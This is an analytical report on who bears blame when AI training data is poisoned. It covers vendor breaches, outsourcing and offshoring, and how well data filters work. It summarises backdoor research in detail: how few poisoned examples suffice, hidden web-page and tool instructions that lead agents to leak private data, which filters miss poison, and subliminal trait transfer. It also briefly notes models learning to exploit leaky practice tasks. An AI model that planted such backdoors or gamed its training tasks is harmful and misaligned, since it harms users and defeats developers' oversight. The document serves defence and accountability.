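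The Mercor breach shows that an outsider can get inside a firm that supplies several leading developers and stay for days, but it doesn't show whether that outsider could have poisoned a model. An intruder who can only read files can steal them, but poisoning them requires permission to change them, and the changed examples then have to get past any later review and reach the developer. Nobody has said publicly whether the stolen credentials allowed changes, or whether the systems held unfinished training data at all. If customers keep the examples on their own platforms, the intruder may never have had access to them.

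Six days is still a worrying duration. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with about 250 documents, and an intruder who did have permission to change files could alter that many in far less time. Halborn, a security company, also warns that knowing how OpenAI collects its data could help attackers poison it more effectively later. No one has reported such an attack.

### When a break-in is the provider's fault

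A hacked vendor is a victim, but it can also be to blame, because any firm that holds the secrets of several AI developers should expect attackers to try to get in. It is harder to say which precautions a vendor could reasonably have been expected to take in March 2026.

One easy precaution was to "pin" software, which means telling computers to install a specific, known version instead of the newest. LiteLLM says that its official package for running the software on a server was unaffected because it pins everything it depends on. Since the malicious versions were available for only 40 minutes, Mercor was probably installing LiteLLM, or another program that relied on it, without a fixed version. Gill's complaint alleges more broadly that Mercor relied on outside software without monitoring it enough.

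In Mercor's favour, it says it was "one of thousands of companies" that the attack hit. Pinning also delays security fixes, because the company no longer upgrades automatically. The number of firms that chose not to pin does not prove that the choice was reasonable, but it makes it harder to call Mercor unusually careless. Mercor's improvements since then do not prove that it was careless before, because any firm tightens its security after an attack.

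Mercor says that it now audits outside software, changes its passwords and keys regularly, restricts its networks, pays independent researchers to look for weaknesses, and monitors its systems around the clock. These measures make a break-in less likely or shorter, but a developer could not use them to check whether somebody had changed a batch between the worker finishing it and the vendor delivering it. LiteLLM solved that problem for its own software by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of every version it had checked, so that users could confirm that their copy was the same. A data vendor could fingerprint each batch as reviewers approve it. If the vendor in the invented case had done this and kept the fingerprints somewhere the intruder could not reach, it would have known that 300 examples had changed.

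How a vendor responds to a break-in can matter more than what it did before. Once it knows about the intruder, it also knows that recent batches may be unsafe. If it delivers them without saying so, it knowingly exposes the developer to a risk, which is worse than having used weak security. Much of the harm is avoidable when the vendor tells its customers promptly and they can recheck those batches. A developer that gets a warning and trains on the batch anyway takes over a large part of the blame. Mercor says it was in direct and regular contact with its customers throughout the investigation.

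### Carelessness about workers and checks

In the original version of the invented case, the worker is allowed to open the files, so passwords and network rules make no difference.

By late 2026, a vendor can only weakly argue that it had no reason to expect a bribe. No such case has come to light, but Souly and colleagues had warned about infiltrated contractors a year earlier, and researchers at the software company ServiceNow had tested an attack in which the attacker poses as a data provider. A danger that experts have described but nobody has yet confirmed calls for modest precautions, and it would be unfair to blame a vendor for omitting extreme ones.

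Checking a random sample is an obvious precaution, and simple arithmetic shows how much it can do. In the invented case 0.6% of the examples are poisoned. If the vendor reviews *n* of them, and its reviewers recognise a share *d* of the poisoned ones they see, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − 0.006*d*)ⁿ

If reviewers recognise every poisoned example they see, the vendor has a 95% chance of finding at least one by reviewing 500 examples. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance drops to 26%, and the vendor would have to review about 5,000 examples, a tenth of the batch, to get back to 95%.

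It is realistic to assume that reviewers will often fail to recognize a planted example, because a security hole in code looks like an ordinary mistake. A reviewer might correct it and move on without suspecting that there are 299 more. The vendor knows, or can easily find out, who wrote each example, so when one turns out to be dangerous, it can check everything else that worker wrote, which a developer with an anonymous batch can't do. The vendor can also limit how many examples any one worker contributes to a batch, which would force the outsider to bribe several people.

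The cost of a check affects whether it was unreasonable to skip it. 茄子 reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a second expert review of a tenth of every batch would take a noticeable part of what remains. Recording who wrote each example costs very little. The vendor in the invented case is therefore most clearly to blame if it kept no such record, or kept one and ignored it after finding a suspicious example. A vendor that only failed to run a background check is less to blame, since the worker may have done nothing wrong before somebody offered him money.

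A vendor that neglected a check deserves criticism for taking the risk, but not blame for the backdoor if the check would have missed the poisoned data anyway.

### Poison that an honest provider passes on

Some providers pass on poisoned data without doing anything obviously wrong. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) studies how this can happen with data for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using websites and software tools. Developers train agents on recordings of tasks that show what the agent saw and did at each step. People can make these recordings, but it is cheaper to have a strong "teacher" model do the tasks and then train a smaller model on its recordings.

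The ServiceNow researchers examined three ways an attacker could introduce a backdoor. The attacker can supply poisoned recordings directly, publish a pretrained model that already has a backdoor and wait for developers to build on it, or hide an instruction in a web page or tool that the teacher will use. In the third attack, the teacher follows the instruction and still finishes its task, so the recording looks like a success and goes into the dataset. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, by Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, compares this to poisoning a farm's soil so that a trusted farmhand harvests contaminated wheat.

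The researchers tested all three attacks on customer service tasks that used software tools and on tasks that involved finding things on websites. A successful attack made the agent send private information to the attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

| Point of compromise | Task | Poisoned recordings | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied recordings | Customer service | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
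| Supplied recordings | Websites | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Pretrained model, then clean fine-tuning | Customer service | None in the new data | Above 90% |
| Pretrained model, then clean fine-tuning | Websites | None in the new data | 100% |
| Tool used by the teacher | Customer service | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Page visited by the teacher | Websites | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.7% |

The amount needed had a fairly sharp lower limit. In customer service, 40 supplied recordings had no effect, 80 worked about 1% of the time, and 100 almost always worked. On websites, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

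A buyer would have been pleased with the data, because the customer-service agent completed 44% of its tasks after training on the recordings from the compromised tool, up from 23% before. Other models had already filtered the website recordings in two rounds. One round gave each recording a goal, and the other removed recordings that made no sense.

The trigger in the tampered-page experiments was the hidden instruction itself, so the agents might have followed it even without poisoned training. Boisvert and colleagues checked this by giving the same text to the smaller models before training. It worked 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on websites, so training on the poisoned recordings had made the models far more likely to follow it.

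### Whether the honest provider could have noticed

Whether such a provider is blameless depends on what it could have found. The researchers ran the recordings through four guardrail models, ready-made programs that flag unsafe text. Each cell of the table gives the share of poisoned recordings the guardrail caught, then the share of harmless ones it flagged by mistake.

| Guardrail | Supplied poison, websites | Supplied poison, customer service | Tampered page, websites | Tampered tool, customer service |
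|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

Most of these results are close to useless. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the harmless customer-service recordings because they contained addresses and card details, as such conversations do. The researchers think guardrails fail because they check actions one at a time. Whether sending data to a server is normal or theft depends on what the user asked for.

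AprielGuard, the exception, caught 69.3% of the poisoned website recordings with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues still count this as a failure, because over 370 poisoned recordings would remain after filtering, more than the 225 that had some effect in their other experiment. They are right that filtering would not have made the data safe, but too harsh if the question is whether the provider could have noticed the poisoning. A collector who saw hundreds of alarms, all genuine, would have known that something was wrong and could have withdrawn the whole collection. The same guardrail gave no useful warning on customer-service recordings.

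A provider that passed on the tampered web pages in October 2025, when the first version of the study appeared, would be hard to blame, because AprielGuard came out only that December. A provider that did the same a year later without running any such check would have a weaker excuse. A provider that passed on poison like that in the tampered customer-service tool still seems to have a good excuse.

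Even then, a provider controls more than its guardrail, since it decides which websites its teacher model visits and can list every outside address the teacher sent data to. It should notice an unfamiliar address that appears in hundreds of recordings. The researchers did not test this check, and it would not catch poison that sends no data anywhere, such as insecure code. If the vendor in the invented case had collected its 50,000 demonstrations by recording a coding agent, and hidden text in a public project had led that agent to write subtle security holes 300 times, an honest and careful vendor might well have missed them.

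### Public sources and the report about DeepSeek R1

Much training data comes from people who never agreed to supply it. According to *AI Integrity*, a report by the American think tank IAPS, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through such data in 2025. He reportedly put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, which later let users get around the model's safety limits.

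The report's summary states this as fact but gives no evidence. Proving it would require showing that the text was in R1's training data and, ideally, that a similar model trained without the text did not react the same way. It would also require ruling out a simpler explanation, that the chatbot found the text through a web search while answering and followed it without having learned anything from it in training. The claim is plausible, given how few documents an attacker needs, but it remains unproven.

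If the story is true, the researcher acted on purpose, and the lack of a contract does not excuse him. He may have meant it as a demonstration, which would make his motive better, but he still would not have asked anyone before changing a product that other people rely on.

A paid vendor has more responsibility for its data than people who publish online without a contract. The vendor has taken money for the work, knows roughly what the data is for, and has told the buyer to expect a certain quality. A programmer who posts careless code has not promised anyone that it is fit for training, and neither has the company that hosts the repository. It would be strange to demand the same checks from a hobbyist whose page a crawler copied. The developer alone decided to use the public data, so the developer should take most of the reasonable precautions.

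### The defence that providers cannot know how their data will be used

A paid vendor's best defence is that it doesn't know what other data the developer will add, how often the model will see each example, or what training will follow. Some backdoors depend on these things, like the one in "Homeopathic Learning" that appeared only when the training data also included clean examples. Developers often deliberately keep this information from vendors, and workers such as Katya don't even learn which company they are working for. It seems unfair to blame someone for not foreseeing a harm when the buyer withheld the information needed to foresee it.

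A vendor can reasonably plead ignorance when the data was harmless by any test it could have run and became dangerous only when combined with something else. This could happen if workers used an odd chatbot to write the data and accidentally introduced a backdoor. If the vendor allowed the chatbot and told the developer, the developer had what it needed to judge the risk. If the vendor hid the chatbot's use, or had promised that people would write everything, not knowing how the data could create a backdoor is no defence, because the vendor knew the data was not what it had claimed.

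The defence fails in the invented case because the 300 examples contain insecure code, which a competent reviewer can recognise as bad without knowing the developer's plans. The vendor can also be at fault without having predicted the particular backdoor, since its checks are meant to catch tampering.

Large vendors also have less excuse for not knowing how their data will be used. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子. Such a firm can't know exactly how developers will train their models, but it knows that its examples will shape models that many people use. A small subcontractor that receives a list of coding tasks and no explanation knows much less, so it has a stronger excuse. If the developer's own secrecy caused that ignorance, the developer can't fairly blame the subcontractor for failing to anticipate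 what would happen to its work.

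## Whether outsourcing and offshoring create responsibility

In the invented case, a vendor and a foreign subcontractor stood between the developer and the worker who took the bribe. Someone might hold the developer responsible for the backdoor just because it arranged the work this way. Writers on AI have hardly discussed that argument, but general ideas about risk supply its parts:

1. A developer that outsources data work gives strangers the power to shape its model.
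2. Layers of subcontracting hide who those strangers are.
3. The developer chose this arrangement to save money or time.
4. Whoever creates a risk for gain must answer for the harm that results.

None of these premises is quite true as stated. Correcting them narrows the conclusion they would support, that the developer must answer for a backdoor in outsourced data even if it did nothing else wrong.

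### How much power a labeller has

A dishonest worker who only rates answers can help plant a backdoor, even as one of thousands. Training pushes the model towards whichever answer the rater preferred, so the worker can prefer the harmful one whenever the prompt contains a trigger.

In 2024 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that poisoned ratings could give a model a universal backdoor, a single word that gets it to comply with harmful requests of any kind. Dutta, Xu and colleagues write in *GREAT* (2025) that this study and similar ones needed to poison 1–5% of the data. In their experiments, the attacker is an annotator who can change a small part of the ratings but knows nothing about how the developer trains. The trigger was an angry tone in a request for help with violence, so there was no fixed phrase to search for. They trained models on ratings Anthropic had published, then tested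 them with angry wordings that had not appeared in training.

| Model | Ratings poisoned | Harmful answers to angry, violent requests | Harmful answers to normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 1% | 42.2% | 14.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 10% | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 1% | 61.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 10% | 76.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 71.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 85.6% | 28.1% |

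These small models were far less safe than a commercial assistant, since they often gave harmful answers without the trigger. Dutta and colleagues also put poisoned examples into both the fine-tuning and the preference training. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned only the preference data, at a rate of 5%, and saw no meaningful effect, so someone who only rates answers may have less power than the table suggests. Poisoning 1% of a set of 100,000 ratings also takes 1,000 ratings, which a subcontractor could easily supply but a single rater could supply only with some persistence.

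Workers who write practice tasks for reinforcement learning can also plant a backdoor, even when an automatic checker, rather than a person, decides which answers to reward. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) left the checker unchanged and added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 mathematics, 10,000 coding or 13,000 science problems, about 2% on average. They tested five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave harmful answers 60–76% of the time, compared with 11–26% for the same models trained on clean tasks. Their scores on ordinary problems were at most 0.4 points lower.

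The poisoned tasks contained openly harmful requests, so a reviewer who read one would probably have rejected it. But one worker could write 200 tasks, so a worker does have the power described in the first premise, at least where nobody reads the work carefully.

A better objection is that a developer's own employees could poison its data just as easily, and would probably have a better idea of what would work. Buying data also isn't always riskier than getting it in other ways. A developer that replaced purchased demonstrations with text from the public web would give anyone who can edit a page a chance to poison its data.

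A developer knows who its own employees are, sees their work, and can question them if something looks wrong. It can do these things with a vendor's workers only through the vendor. Outsourcing therefore moves the existing power to plant a backdoor from employees to people the developer cannot supervise directly.

### What the layers of subcontracting hide

Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that was subcontracted repeatedly until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The first 5% of the items were done carefully and the rest were padding. A buyer who checks only the start of a delivery would miss the padding, but a random sample would expose it at once.

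Padding is fraud rather than poisoning, and nobody has reported a backdoor in this data. But if the firms in such a chain don't notice or don't care that 95% of a delivery is worthless, they are very unlikely to spot a dangerous 0.6%.

A vendor could object that its workers are hidden only from the developer. The vendor knows them and may be better at judging them than the developer would be. It also has decent reasons for not passing on their names, since workers have a right to some privacy and the vendor doesn't want a customer to hire its best people directly. The developer's secrecy also protects it, because workers like Katya cannot leak a client's plans if they don't know who the client is.

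This defence is fair for a vendor that recruits its own workers, but it weakens with each layer of subcontracting, because after two or three the vendor may not know who did the work either. The developer also doesn't need workers' names. It could ask which firms will do the work and require each example to carry a number that stands for one worker. A developer that never asked is mostly responsible for not knowing.

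### Whether developers outsource to save money

Developers now outsource some data work to well-paid American professionals, so outsourcing is no longer only a way to save money on cheap foreign labour. According to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, vendors such as Scale AI hired contractors in poor countries early in the AI boom to do fairly simple labelling. Mercor was one of the first to pay American professionals large sums, and most of its competitors have since done the same. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimated that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on such services. Huxiu reports that Handshake AI, another vendor, employs about 800 experts full-time.

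Developers buy much of this data because they lack the skills to produce it themselves. Few of them employ enough cardiologists to grade a model's medical answers, for example. Outsourcing that work to cardiologists adds the risk of a hidden backdoor, but it probably makes the model's medical answers safer.

The argument still holds if its premise is instead that the developer outsourced for its own benefit, which is nearly always true. How much blame the developer deserves still depends on what that benefit was. A developer that hires an outside doctor because she knows more medicine has a good reason to accept some risk. Saving money by taking the lowest bid is a bad reason if the price is too low for anyone to do the work properly, and a developer that pays a few yuan for an item that takes an expert an hour should be able to work that out.

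### Whether whoever gains from a risk must answer for it

It is a long-standing legal principle that people who profit from a risk should pay for the harm it causes. This is one of the usual reasons for making employers pay for harm that their employees do at work. Applied to bought data, though, the principle seems too broad, because it would make everyone who gained from the risk responsible. The vendor and the subcontractor earned fees from the same batch, the customer saved its programmers' time, and even the injured users got a product they wanted.

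Two restrictions make the principle more useful. It should cover only risks imposed on people who had no say in them, which includes users, since nobody asked them about subcontracting. It should also weigh most heavily on whoever controlled the size of the risk. The developer decided how much data to buy, from whom, at what price, and how much of it to check before training. The developer can also spread the cost of compensation over all its customers, while a small subcontractor would go bankrupt.

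These are good reasons to make the developer pay for the harm, but they don't show that it deserves blame. "Answer for" can mean either, and the argument is convincing only when it means paying. A developer that took every sensible precaution would still have created a risk for gain, so under the principle it would owe as much as a careless one. The corrected premises do support a duty to prevent harm. Someone who benefits from handing power over a model to people they can't supervise should take precautions in proportion to that power.

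### What a foreign location may change

The argument so far does not depend on where the workers are. Outsourcing means another firm does the work, and offshoring means the work is done in another country. A developer can offshore without outsourcing by opening its own labelling office abroad, and the chain in Huxiu's article was outsourced but apparently stayed within China. The vendor's address is also a poor guide to where its labellers work. Hovde, who works on policy at the American advocacy group ARI, gives the example of Sapien, a firm founded in Canada with a headquarters in San Francisco and labellers all over the world, especially in China.

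A foreign location could still matter in several ways.

| Matter | What may be harder abroad | What weakens the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The developer may not be able to get or read criminal, employment and education records | A local vendor may read them better than the developer reads those at home |
| Worker accounts | If a platform favours some countries, people elsewhere have a reason to share or rent an approved account | Workers at home can lend their accounts too |
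| State pressure | A government could order or persuade a firm to alter data or hand it over | It depends on the government, and the developer's own may also apply pressure |
| Access for inspectors | An auditor may need a visa or a permit, and local law may keep the files in the country | Firms at home can refuse as well unless the contract gives a right to inspect |
| Court judgments | The winner of a lawsuit may have to ask a foreign court to enforce it | A bankrupt firm at home can't pay either |

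The first two make it harder to know who is writing the data. An approved account shows only that somebody once passed a check, and anyone could be renting it. Only state pressure gives a supplier a new motive to poison the data. Poor access for inspectors and unenforceable judgments matter mainly after something has gone wrong, although a firm that expects neither inspection nor a lawsuit may also take less care.

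For a developer, losing a claim against a foreign data supplier is mostly a financial risk. Injured users can't realistically sue that supplier, which strengthens the case for making the developer pay, because the developer chose it.

### Whether location predicts poisoning

Nobody can calculate how often vendors in different countries poison their data, because there is no confirmed case of a paid vendor passing on a backdoor. The only evidence is of less serious failures of control, which have happened in several places. One was the padded order of Chinese data for the Chinese market, and another was the six-day intrusion into the systems of Mercor, an American company.

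In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026), two organisers of a Chinese AI safety community, describe unreliable practice tasks that Chinese vendors sell to Chinese laboratories. As an example, they cite tasks that the phone maker Xiaomi released publicly, two-thirds of which leaked information through their records of past code changes. A model can learn to exploit such leaks instead of solving the problem. Employees told them that laboratories assign too few people to catch this because project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities. The laboratories check poorly even though they share a country and a language with the vendors.

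These examples show that buying from a domestic supplier is a poor substitute for checking the data. They don't establish that foreign suppliers are as safe as domestic ones, since journalists and researchers report what they happen to find.

Hovde's own test is more useful than a supplier's location. She considers foreign suppliers healthy for American AI if they gain more from good data and a good reputation than from delivering untrustworthy data for a government, and if the United States doesn't come to depend on one foreign source for a critical kind of data. An Indian company with many American customers could easily pass, while a company controlled by a rival state could fail even if its office were in California. She would let American developers buy freely from most foreign firms, and have the Commerce Department step in when a rival state's company supplies data for uses like critical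 infrastructure.

Her paper treats sabotage as the worst case and gives no example of a labelling firm that has tried it. This is reasonable for a warning to government, but it would not justify calling a developer careless merely because its labellers live abroad.

### Identity, pay and working conditions

Vendors have had more ordinary trouble making sure that the right person does the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that contractors on ChatGPT projects lost their jobs after using AI to complete evaluation tasks, which the project's rules prohibited. The rules also banned Grammarly, a writing assistant, and AI-text detectors. People in the Chinese industry told Huxiu (虎嗅网) that some vendors get experts to endorse data that a model wrote, and Huxiu also mentions experts who merely lend their names.

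In both cases the buyer is wrong about who made the data. An undeclared chatbot could introduce odd traits, and the buyer's mistake also weakens any later investigation, because investigators would start by questioning an expert who never saw the examples.

Pay probably affects how careful workers are. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, compares Scale AI's labelling platform, Remotasks, with the one run by its rival Surge AI. Surge recruited more selectively, controlled quality more tightly and paid better, at around $30 an hour. According to the article, it also overtook Scale in revenue, so paying for quality did not keep it from succeeding commercially. Despite Surge's higher pay, workers in California are suing both companies over unpaid wages and over being classed as contractors instead of employees.

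Very low pay makes workers hurry more reliably than it makes them easier to bribe, and a planted mistake is harder to see in a batch full of hurried ones. At the prices in Huxiu's article, a worker earns 450 to 900 yuan for 300 items, so an outsider could double that income with a small bribe. But if each of the 300 coding demonstrations took an hour at $30, the worker would earn $9,000, and a serious attacker could afford to double that too. Higher pay helps mainly by giving workers a job they would be sorry to lose.

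Closer supervision can intrude on workers' privacy. In October 2026, Euronews' *Зачем Big Tech знать, над чем вы работаете?* covered accusations that Scale AI was spying on the people who train AI for it. A developer can reasonably expect a vendor to know who wrote each example, but that doesn't entitle either company to watch everything else on the worker's computer.

### American vendors that serve Chinese laboratories

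In 2026 politicians and journalists began to argue about American companies that label data for Chinese AI laboratories. On 5 August, Forbes reported that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, some of which also work for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter that retells the Forbes story, two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure, which they based on market-size estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

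The $500 million figure is therefore an estimate built on other estimates, and publicly known revenue accounts for only part of it. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories. Its gross revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, so those second-quarter sales came to at most about $12 million and probably nearer $6 million. AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Unless AfterQuery's actual total is far higher, most of the $500 million must go to other vendors, such as Surge, which doesn't disclose its customers.

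Huxiu estimates China's entire budget for core, high-end data at one to two billion yuan, or less than $300 million. This estimate and the $500 million one may cover different things. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the $500 million covers data labelling broadly, with no separate figure for the practice environments used in reinforcement learning.

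Companies already trade training data across borders, and this trade may grow. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office next year and hopes to win more customers there, including Chinese developers. Scale AI, by contrast, walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 over national security concerns.

Critics worry that American expertise is leaking to China. Representative Michael McCaul told the New York Post that American companies "package up our best human expertise" for firms tied to the Chinese military (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). He wants vendors to choose between doing business with China and holding government contracts. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the government could stop sales to China under existing law.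 *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (Global Times, 2026) presents the Chinese side's reply.

According to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, the founders of two other vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor's sales to China, and Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Their accusation is also about giving away know-how, and none of these critics suggests that a Chinese customer has used a vendor to tamper with an American model.

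Two committees of the US House of Representatives addressed the subject in a report of 20 November 2026. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), from the Select Committee on the CCP, announces the report as an investigation of Chinese models with downloadable weights and how American companies come to use them. The House Homeland Security Committee lists among the joint findings that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC models" (PRC being the People's Republic of China). The same finding covers the copying of American models' abilities, so it is again about leakage.

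Another finding, more relevant to backdoors, is that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. However, the suspected hidden behaviour is in finished models that American companies download, not in data that American developers buy.

A laboratory that buys data from a vendor doesn't get access to the files of the vendor's other customers, so it couldn't tamper with them directly. It could pressure a vendor that depended on its business, but hardly one that gets 2% of its revenue from China. Ready-made datasets are a more realistic danger. Roko's Basilisk describes how vendors build these once and sell them to several laboratories. If somebody poisoned one, the same examples could reach developers in both the United States and China. Chinese buyers would face the same difficulties in vetting, inspecting and suing an American vendor that Americans associate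 with China.

### What separates blameworthy outsourcing from ordinary purchasing

Buying data can't by itself make a developer blameworthy, because all the large developers do it. Blame depends on what the developer knew or could have learned by asking, and on whether it took more precautions as it gave up more control.

Suppose the developer in the invented case had asked who would do the work and learned from the vendor about the foreign subcontractor. Suppose it had also agreed to a price that covered a second review, required every example to carry the ID number of the worker who wrote it, and read a random sample before training, but the bribed worker's examples had still got through. The developer might still owe the injured users compensation, but it would be hard to say what the developer had done wrong.

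Suppose a developer took the lowest of several bids, although the other bidders had explained why careful work costs more. It let the vendor subcontract without telling it, kept the data's purpose secret from everyone, and trained on the batch the day it arrived because the release was late. The developer is to blame for taking that risk, and would be equally to blame if the subcontractor were local. Each of these choices can be blameless if something else makes up for it. For example, secrecy is acceptable if the developer does the checks that the vendor can't do without knowing the data's purpose.

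Offshoring adds to a developer's blame only when the developer ignored a specific problem that came with the foreign location, such as a supplier controlled by a hostile government or workers whose identity nobody could confirm. A developer that knew of such a problem and kept the data out of models that write security-critical code dealt with the problem sensibly.

Like a vendor that neglected its checks, the developer is to blame for the backdoor itself only if better purchasing would have made a difference. Worker numbers would not have prevented the bribe, but they would have made it easy to limit each worker to a few dozen examples, which has been too few to plant a backdoor in most experiments so far.

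## How far a developer can screen the data it buys

Careful purchasing makes a developer less likely to receive poisoned data, and screening gives it a chance to remove any that arrives before training. A developer can hardly be obliged to find poison that no known method can detect, so the extent of its duty depends on how well screening works. Current methods reliably catch crude poison but almost never catch the most sophisticated kind, and a developer doesn't know which kind, if any, a new batch contains.

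### The main screening methods

The simplest method is to remove duplicates. A program computes a short fingerprint of each example and drops exact repeats, then looks for near-copies by comparing overlapping runs of words. This stops an attacker who pastes in the same text 300 times, but an attacker can get around it by writing 300 different examples.

Another simple method removes outliers. A program turns each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then flags the examples furthest from the others. Poisoned examples that resemble ordinary ones get through, and the program may throw out good examples that are rare, such as code in an unusual language.

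Statistical anomaly detection looks for patterns across the whole batch. One version compares how often each word occurs in the batch and in ordinary text, then flags examples containing words that are suspiciously common in the batch. Another searches the embeddings for a small group of examples that differ from the rest in the same way, as examples with the same trigger might.

A developer can also have a language model score each example against written criteria, one at a time, and then remove those that score badly. Because the model can process an example's meaning, it might detect a security hole that word counts would miss. But if it only sees examples separately, it can't detect that an innocent phrase appears in 300 insecure programs.

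A developer can have a model paraphrase every example, which may remove hidden patterns but doesn't identify the poisoned examples. This would do little in the invented case, because a rewrite that kept the code working exactly as before would also keep the security hole.

Finally, a developer can compare the batch with data it trusts, such as examples its own employees wrote. It can check how word counts differ between the two, or train a classifier to tell them apart and examine which features the classifier uses. The trusted data has to cover the same kind of work, though, and a developer with plenty of such data would have less reason to buy more.

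### What a filter's error rates mean

A filter's true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags. Suppose the developer in the invented case runs a filter with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% on its 50,000 demonstrations, 300 of which are poisoned.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
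|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Clean | 2,485 | 47,215 | 49,700 |
| Total | 2,665 | 47,335 | 50,000 |

If the developer deletes everything the filter flags, it loses 2,485 good examples and still trains on 120 poisoned ones. Those 120 might be too few to create a backdoor, but the developer couldn't rely on that, because Sanderson and colleagues once created one with only 90.

A second filter with the same error rates would reduce the 120 to 48 if its errors were independent of the first filter's. However, two filters usually miss some of the same poison, because poison that resembles ordinary data by one filter's criteria often does by the other's.

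The filter is more useful if somebody reads what it flags, because 6.8% of the flagged examples are poisoned, compared with 0.6% of the whole batch. If reviewers recognise one in ten of the poisoned examples they see, then to have a 95% chance of recognising at least one, they would need to read about 440 flagged examples, compared with 5,000 picked at random. The developer could then hold back the batch and ask the vendor to identify who wrote the poisoned example.

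No one would have suspected poison from the number of flagged examples, 2,665, because the same filter would flag about 2,500 in a batch with no poison. Reading all the flagged examples at ten minutes each would take about 444 hours. If each demonstration took an hour to write, that is less than 1% of the time spent writing the batch, so a developer that deletes the flagged examples unread can't easily argue that reading them would have taken too long.

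### How filters do against known attacks

Real filters vary far more than this example suggests. *TraceGuard* (2026) compared several on 19 poisoned collections of images and text. Its own new filter caught at least 90% of the poison in every collection, but also flagged up to 16.2% of the clean examples. The three older filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on average, and the best of them wrongly flagged 23% of the clean data. Results for text can be just as poor. The guardrails in "Malice in Agentland" missed nearly all the poison in most tests.

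Furukawa and Oprea's September 2026 study, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, is closer to the situation of a developer that buys data from many people. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 good ones from a public set of mathematics exercises. The poison made the trained model more likely to repeat other contributors' questions to an outsider, so it was not a typical backdoor. But the poisoned examples looked like normal exercises, as a careful attacker's would.

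They tried three anomaly detectors, each on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together, and set each to flag the most unusual 2%. They also had a language model judge every complete example for safety, confidentiality and other qualities. Five of these ten setups caught no poisoned examples. The best by overall score was CVDD, a detector that learns what normal text looks like. Applied to the responses, it caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of its flags were correct. The language model judge caught 4.1%, and 1.7% of its flags were correct, no better than picking examples at random.

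Furukawa and Oprea conclude that filtering is largely ineffective, which is true of filtering that simply deletes what it flags. The results from one detector, CVDD, would still have been a useful warning. They work out at about 38 poisoned examples among roughly 100 flagged ones, few enough for one person to read in a day or two. But a developer wouldn't have known in advance to trust CVDD or to run it on the responses. It caught nothing when Furukawa and Oprea ran it on the instructions.

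### Traits that no reader can see

Even a perfect reader would find nothing wrong with data that works by subliminal learning, like the number lists in "Homeopathic Learning". Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes their main experiment. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning.

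The student normally has to start from the same base model as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues proved that when the two share a starting point, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. Blank and colleagues suggest that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. The easiest way for the student to imitate those numbers is to learn the same shift, which also gives it the love of owls. A different model represents owls differently, so training it on the numbers doesn't have the same effect.

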